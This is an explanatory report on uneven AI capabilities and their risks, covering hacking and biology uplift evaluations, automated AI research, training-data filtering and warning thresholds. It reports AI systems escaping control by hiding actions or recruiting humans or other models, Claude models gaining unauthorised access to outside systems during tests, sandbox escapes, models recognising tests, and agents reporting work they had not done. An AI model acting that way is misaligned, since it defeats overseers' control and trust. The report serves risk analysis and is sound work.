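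Repeated attempts can partly replace the person. Ten independent attempts by the model alone have a 61% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are often not independent, since a model may keep failing for the same reason, and a failed attack can alert the victim. Still, an attacker can often tolerate a failure rate that no hospital would accept. Coey's general point is that a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, and its worst when one failure could be catastrophic.

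Abilities don't combine this neatly. Some jobs are too messy to divide into tasks, as Coey notes, and a person with little technical skill may not notice when the model's technical advice is wrong. Both problems make the partnership less dangerous than the table implies. But Coey also expects people to design new sequences of tasks that use only steps AI does well. An attacker could do the same, and so could a capable model, so a weakness protects us only if the harmful plan can't be redesigned to avoid it.

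### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

A person who misuses a model supplies the intention and often much of the skill. The danger depends on whether the model provides what that person is missing, so one strong ability can be enough. A model's weaknesses can also make misuse easier. Morris and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with strong skills in cyberattack and little resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Coey's example is a model that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging people's intentions.

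Accidents are also more likely when a model is strong in one respect and weak in another. Morris and colleagues describe the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, in which a system has superhuman power in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. A weak model would rarely get the chance to do this, because nobody would put it in charge of anything important. People who see a spike in a model's abilities can come to trust it with work that its weaknesses make unsafe, and Morris and colleagues warn that users may overestimate a model's capability floor for this reason.

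Jaggedness is most reassuring about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. To keep evading them, a system would probably have to plan, hide its actions and adapt when people responded. Morris and colleagues argue that a highly jagged specialist may lack the breadth to do all this and would still depend on people, so it arguably carries a lower risk than a smooth agent. They call for empirical research on the question. Toner also thinks it would be good for AI control if centaurs persisted. AI control means using other AI systems to monitor and restrain a powerful system that may not be trustworthy.

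But needing human help is a safeguard only if people notice what they are helping with. A system could hire someone or persuade a user to do an innocent-looking task. It might also get help from other models. In the table, C and D both fail alone, but if C leaves the persuasion to D, the pair has scores of 9, 9 and 7 and can carry out the plan without human help. A developer who tests each model separately could miss this.

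### If capability doesn't set the pace

Some people expect AI's effects to come slowly for reasons other than the models' limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast society transforms will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask how to make the trials faster, instead of just citing them as an obstacle.

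Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drew the reply about biosecurity. They distinguished inventing AI methods from developing applications and adopting them, and expected transformative effects to take decades. They also expected control to stay mainly with people and organizations.

This argument seems stronger for the benefits of AI than for misuse. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and change its procedures, while a criminal has to do almost none of this. Criminals are limited by other things, such as money and the need for reliable accomplices, but AI may reduce some of these limits. Slow adoption should do more to prevent accidents than misuse, at least where organizations are slow because they are careful.

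Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that danger is distant. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks. Someone who rejects their view of the pace of change could still agree with them about resilience.

Toner focuses less on where AI will end up than on the order in which abilities arrive, the time between them and how intensively people can use each one. Some abilities may be easy to scale up 100,000-fold while others remain hard to use at all. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The final temperature is easy to predict, but the fluid can swirl violently before reaching it, which matters a great deal to anything inside the box.

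In the example with three abilities, two models could both reach 9, 9 and 9 after gaining those abilities in different orders. If technical skill rises first, the main danger may for a long time be misuse by people who can do the planning and persuasion themselves. If planning and persuasion rise first, people would have more reason to worry about manipulation and less about technical attacks. Toner adds that the order affects who gains power and who can respond, which then affects how people develop AI. She thinks AI could remain jagged and still cause great disruption soon and eventually surpass people at everything.

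### How long will the weaknesses last?

There is some agreement that the weaknesses will last a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes expectations shared with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both camps expect that through at least 2029, unless much stronger AI arrives first, models will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and stay unsuitable for settings that demand high reliability. Morris and colleagues also expect uneven competence to last, but say a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself whatever it was bad at.

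The main argument for a quick end to jaggedness is that AI will take over AI research and use it to fix its own weaknesses. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). OpenAI is working towards automating AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that it has an automated research intern and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set the company's research priorities.

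Good's argument starts with a machine that has no weaknesses in research, but current models have several. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The model did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The model drew conclusions from small, artificial datasets and gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the work, it mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach, and it used less than half of its budget.

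There were only two graders, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. But the results are similar in other sciences. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine frontier agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the research. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

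AI could still speed up research a lot without being able to do all of it. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine learning research, so a spike in coding could help even if the models have few good ideas. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the opposite warning, that saving effort at one stage may not shorten the whole process. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a formula for how much the remaining human tasks would hold research back, even with unlimited computing power for running AI researchers:

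maximum research output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The maximum is then about 6 times what the human researchers could produce alone if half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times if 90% are. On these assumptions, a fairly small weakness in research wouldn't prevent an enormous acceleration, though computing power is limited in practice.

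In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both this maximum and the amount of research the existing chips can do. The best estimates, both very uncertain, are that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of the maximum and 1.07 doublings of the research the chips can do. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations.

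But the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks steadily towards zero as AI improves, which is a large part of what people disagree about. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this decline from the length of software and research tasks that models can complete. Kapoor and colleagues point out that most measurements of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks with easily verified results, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. If they are right, Tadepalli's estimate could be much too high for research judgment. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new AI systems.

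Faster research wouldn't necessarily remove every weakness, either. An automated researcher trying to improve a model's business strategy or literary taste would still need a good way to check whether the model had improved. The researcher might invent better checks, or methods that need fewer of them. Coey is fairly optimistic about this. AI has already made steady progress on several skills that evolution favored in humans, including recognizing faces and understanding other people, and Coey sees no reason for scientific judgment to be different.

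Some weaknesses could disappear long before others. According to Fortune (2026), many AI safety experts fear that work on alignment, which aims to make models follow human intentions and values, wouldn't keep up if AI's other abilities began improving much faster. In that case, automated research would remove the weaknesses that make AI dependent on people before those that make it untrustworthy.

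The change could also be abrupt. Model C has scores of 9, 9 and 5. One more point in persuasion would enable it to carry out the plan alone, but would raise its average only from 7.7 to 8.

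## Cyberattack, biology and AI research: which dangerous abilities have come first

Cyberattack is the first dangerous capability to arrive. AI models can now take over simulated company networks without help and have found real flaws in widely used software. In biology, models beat experts on difficult written questions, but the largest public trial found little sign that they help beginners succeed in a laboratory. In AI research, models do a growing share of the work but are still poor at telling good ideas from bad ones.

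### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Anthropic had decided not to release this model to the public because of its hacking abilities.

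A real attack links many such steps. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

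In November 2025, AISI estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

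These skills also work outside simulations. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that the Mythos family helped uncover 271 security flaws in Firefox, some up to 20 years old. A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has reported, although it may recognise a type of mistake it has seen before.

Some of the evidence from real systems is accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents are rare. The four incidents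 show, however, that skill in simulations carries over to at least some real targets.

We don't know whether models can beat a competent defender. Nobody was monitoring AISI's simulated networks, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulations also started after the attacker had gained access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

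Open-weight models are some way behind the frontier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Even so, the two institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without help once someone had given it access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model well below the frontier can therefore still be dangerous to organisations with poor security.

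Hacking, like mathematics, is easier to train because its results can be checked. Checkable results also help when someone uses the model, since it can see that one attempt failed and try another. Mythos Preview kept getting further in AISI's simulations as its token budget rose to 100 million, and AISI expects that more would help. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest, in which defenders must use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them. The argument applies best to software that attackers can copy and study in private, because they get far fewer tries against a live network whose owners notice failed attempts.

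In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described them as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model the company had released. In November, Mythos 5.2 improved again at finding flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions like those a virologist might ask a colleague when an experiment goes wrong. Götting and colleagues, who published it in 2025, found that expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with little knowledge of biology on this test and seven others, all done at a computer. Those with access to AI were about four times as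 accurate as those with only the internet.

Laboratory work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. The staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

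The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did, and five of the 76 without it. The table compares these results with what people had expected.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team's assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
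| Forecast by experts and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both predictions overestimated how many beginners would succeed, and in both, AI more than doubled the success rate. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

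Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling this evidence, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably helped beginners a little, but are unlikely to have helped them as much as the written tests might suggest.

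People seem to have struggled partly because they lacked practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading instructions. In the DNA task, the models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner has little chance of noticing. People who used AI more heavily weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells.

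The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its later weeks. Developers have since tested much stronger models using other methods. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

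Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by giving teams two difficult planning exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In the virus exercise, 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

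These exercises measured how well people plan at a computer, and some of the teams were experts, so the results can't show how beginners would do in a laboratory with a 2026 model. The Active Site results are also a poor guide to that, because models have improved so much since. We can conclude from this evidence that biology has lagged behind hacking, but not by how much.

### Physical skill

A model that could run laboratory equipment would need less physical help from people. In July 2026, Anthropic tested how close models were to this by giving them control of several robots, mostly in simulation (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). When models had to direct a robot arm one movement at a time to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they fully succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. None of them got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

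Real conditions would have been harder, because the team paused the simulation while the models computed their responses. Balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands per second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds. The models did much better when they supervised a separate network already trained to move the robot. In that setup, the strongest models could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments.

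Berman and colleagues tested models on a pinball game they had invented, which no model had seen before, and on balancing a pendulum, a standard exercise that is common in training data. On both tasks, most newer models did about as well as older ones on the first attempt but improved much more after seeing what had gone wrong. If the newer models had stored more knowledge of the tasks, they should have done better from the start, so learning from feedback explains their improvement better than retrieval does.

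The July figures are probably out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations since then. A robot arm fixed to a bench is also much easier to control than a humanoid, since it can't fall over and usually has time to correct a mistake. Berman and colleagues mention laboratory automation as a plausible use for such an arm. A lack of practical skill may therefore stop limiting AI in the laboratory long before robots can do what people can do in a kitchen.

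### AI research

AI research ability is dangerous mainly because it could speed up the development of all the other dangerous abilities. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or too strict about what counts as leading.

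Mowshowitz reports that METR, which tests what AI systems can do by themselves, estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The 26% and 1.9 estimates can therefore both be right only if AI also helps a great deal with the work that people lead.

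People disagree about what such figures mean for risk. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1, because the model was well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz objects to a similar decision about Mythos 5.2, and cites METR's estimate. Both could be right about the facts, since a model that is worse than the researchers it helps can still make them much faster.

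Models do best at research when they can measure their own progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Each fault came with a way to measure it, so the agents could test ideas and keep only those that improved the measurement.

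TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), leaves out that kind of feedback. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. The model's score is clearly below the human level but not clearly above chance, because with so few pairs it has a standard error of about 5 points. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others scored close to it.

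GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is a striking exception to the rule that models improve at everything together, because it is among the strongest models in the world on most tests. The experts' choices aren't necessarily correct, and a model might disagree with them for good reasons. But the score fits other evidence, such as the poor sense of novelty that graders noticed in Mythos 5.2 and the weak research papers that Kirgis and colleagues got from Claude Opus 4.8.

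Poor judgment slows research more when each experiment takes more time and computing power. If testing an idea takes an hour on a small model, an agent can try hundreds of mediocre ideas and keep the few that work. If it takes a month and a large share of a company's chips, somebody has to choose well beforehand. We should therefore expect AI to take over research with small experiments and measurable results first, while people decide which large experiments to run, at least until models get better at TASTE-like judgments or small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

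### Taking dangerous material out of training

If a model's skill at something dangerous consists mainly of stored material, leaving that material out of training should remove most of the skill. Moonshot ran such an experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Kimi's announcement describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the original pretraining. Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose as this later training grew, and traced the rise to security-related documents and exercises in the training mix. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed both before the release but kept general programming tasks.

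Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, without the security material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

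Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points by which the unfiltered version beat Kimi K3, or 83% of the improvement. Most of the new hacking skill must have come from something other than the material Moonshot removed. General programming practice is the obvious candidate, because getting much better at understanding how programs work also makes it easier to see how they can fail.

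This is evidence against the idea that models hack mainly by recalling examples of attacks, but it is weaker than it might appear from the numbers, because Moonshot did not change the original pretraining. Kimi K3 had presumably already learned a great deal about hacking, and better programming skills may have helped the new model use that knowledge. The filter may also have missed some material. And applying stored programming procedures to security problems still counts as retrieval in Chollet's sense.

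Models sometimes remember answers in this field. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company threw out 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions to a secure-coding test because the model had recalled the published fix.

Removing dangerous knowledge has worked much better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that researchers trained from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models largely lacked knowledge of these threats, and the filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. However, they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

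The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that biological danger depends on stored facts and hacking danger doesn't. The biology team filtered the data for all of pretraining, while Moonshot filtered it only for the later stages. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the biology models. The biology tests also mostly measured knowledge, whereas Moonshot's test required the model to complete a task. A small model that had never read anything about computer security would probably do badly on questions about it too.

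There is a better reason to expect a difference. Everything that determines whether a program has a flaw is in the program, so a model that can read and run the code could in principle find the flaw by reasoning and testing. People learned how viruses and cells behave from the results of experiments, and a model can't work out those results by reasoning alone. Without access to a laboratory or reference material, it must rely on what it has stored.

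But stored facts aren't necessarily what makes biology dangerous. Everyone in the Active Site trial could search the internet, and half could also ask models with a great deal of biological knowledge, yet over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks. A lack of practical skill seems to have held beginners back more than missing facts did. Filtering should therefore do more to limit the help a model gives to people who already have that skill, especially if the facts are hard to find elsewhere.

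A fairer comparison would filter both biology and hacking out of the same model's pretraining, then test the model on practical problems with and without reference documents. If the documents restored most of the lost performance in biology but not in hacking, biology would depend more on facts and hacking more on practised skill. The answer matters especially for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If danger came mainly from stored material, they could remove much of it before release. Moonshot tried this with hacking, and the model it released still solves 81% of the tasks.

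## How well warning signs track dangerous abilities

A warning sign is an observation, such as a test score, that is meant to show that a dangerous capability is near or present. To be useful, it has to correlate with the danger and appear early enough for somebody to act.

How much time it leaves depends on the speed of progress. Suppose an ability doubles every D months, and a developer raises the alarm when it reaches a fraction f of the dangerous level. Then:

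warning time = D × log₂(1/f)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. At that rate, an alarm set at half the dangerous level gives eight months' notice. Three months later, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which shortens the notice to 4.7 months. If defenders need a year to prepare, the alarm has to go off at about 35% of the dangerous level at the slower rate and about 17% at the faster one. A threshold that was cautious when a developer set it can therefore be too late a year afterwards.

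### Overall capability scores

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model needn't take every test. In its simplest form:

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

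Open-weight models trail the best closed models by more on hacking than on the general index, so the general score tracks hacking ability imperfectly. Epoch AI found that they have trailed by an average of four months on the general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch's separate hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Someone who judged GLM-5.3 by the general lag would have overestimated its hacking ability by two or three months of progress, which is a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 if hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months.

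The comparison is rough because one figure averages several models and the other describes a single model. Still, it suggests that general scores track hacking ability fairly well. They probably track how much models help with biological weapons less well, since models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners little help in the laboratory.

Morris and colleagues suggest watching the capability floor, the level a model reaches on nearly all the tasks considered. They expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the floor rises, because complicated attacks draw on several abilities. But they want evaluators to track spikes as well as the floor, because a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor.

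Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the history of hacking gives it mixed support. In July 2026 none of the models Anthropic tested could get a humanoid robot to stand up, so a floor that included robotics would have been close to zero, even though Mythos Preview had already taken over a simulated company network that spring. A floor covering only planning, memory and coding might have given some warning, but an evaluator must already have a good idea of what the danger depends on to choose those tasks.

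### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, many of them much less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), they included some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

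A rough calculation shows how a strong model can stay under the line. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that some Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives:

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

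Nesov also notes that "most" allows exceptions, and the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have exceeded 10²⁶. But the compute needed to match them keeps falling. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient (both again his guesses), a developer could now build an equally good model with 10²⁶ operations, and any further gain in efficiency would bring it under the threshold.

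High compute doesn't guarantee high ability, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Compute provides early warning, but low compute no longer rules out a dangerous model.

### Pretraining loss

A newer proposal is to track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives each correct next token xᵢ a probability pᵢ, the loss over N tokens is:

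loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

A lower loss means better prediction. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in efficiency. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

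Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures behind his argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

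| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between them to reinforcement learning. Anthropic chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how well loss tracks ability in general. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had nearly the same loss, so loss alone would not have shown most of OpenAI's progress in between.

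Comparing loss across companies is even harder because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.8, a model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

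### Testing for the danger itself

Developers can also test for dangerous abilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers can't test whether a model would help people build weapons by letting them build weapons, so they use substitutes such as written questions or simulations of some of the steps. These are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes may still be unable to help with a real attack. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, every dangerous model passes the test, and so do half of the others. Failing reduces the probability that a model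 is dangerous from 10% to zero, but passing raises it only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%.

A developer whose model passes therefore often cannot rule the danger out. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer exclude the possibility, so it released the model with stronger protections.

That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but once every new model passes the test, a pass provides no information, and the probability in the example stays at 10%. The developer then has to rely on evidence that is slower to collect or easier to dispute, such as laboratory trials and expert opinion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under the same level of protection, but he thought the company's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to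 give reliable answers for Opus 5.

A low score can also mean the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do. Mythos Preview kept getting further in AISI's simulated attacks as its token budget grew, so a test with a smaller budget would have made it look safer. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem Pachocki expects to get worse, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

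### Why failures on easy tasks are little comfort

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by Joshua Gans, contains mathematics that helps show how much a failure such as misreading clocks should reassure people that a model isn't a threat.

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known point to the next. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so for a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is:

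σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The squared error is 0.5 in the middle of a short span and 2 in the middle of a long one. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person at a random point on the bridge is on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of the length. A model can therefore improve a lot on average and remain just as uneven in relative terms.

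An evaluator can use the same mathematics to estimate a model's ability at untested tasks from its scores on a few others. Suppose the difference in ability between two tasks has a variance of 1 per unit of distance between them, and hacking becomes dangerous at a score of +2. The evaluator has tested only clock reading, where the model scored −2. If hacking is 9 units from clock reading, the best guess for the hacking score is also −2, but the standard deviation is √9, or 3, which leaves a 9% chance that the true score is above +2. If hacking were only 1 unit away, the chance would be about 0.003%.

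If the evaluator adds a programming test between the two tasks, 1 unit from hacking, and the model scores +1.5, the chance that its hacking ability is dangerous rises to 31%. The clock result no longer matters, because only the nearest result on each side of a task carries any information about it. No task has been tested on the far side of hacking, so the uncertainty keeps growing with distance from the programming test. New dangerous abilities are often in this position, because they lie beyond the hardest things earlier models could do.

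Real tasks don't lie on a line, and nobody knows the distances between them. General ability also affects almost every task, so a distant result is probably more informative than it is in this example. But the example still shows why the intuition about clocks is wrong. Reading a clock and hacking a network may be close together for people, but we have little reason to think they are for AI. A failure is much more reassuring if the harmful plan requires the ability the model lacks.

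### Sudden jumps

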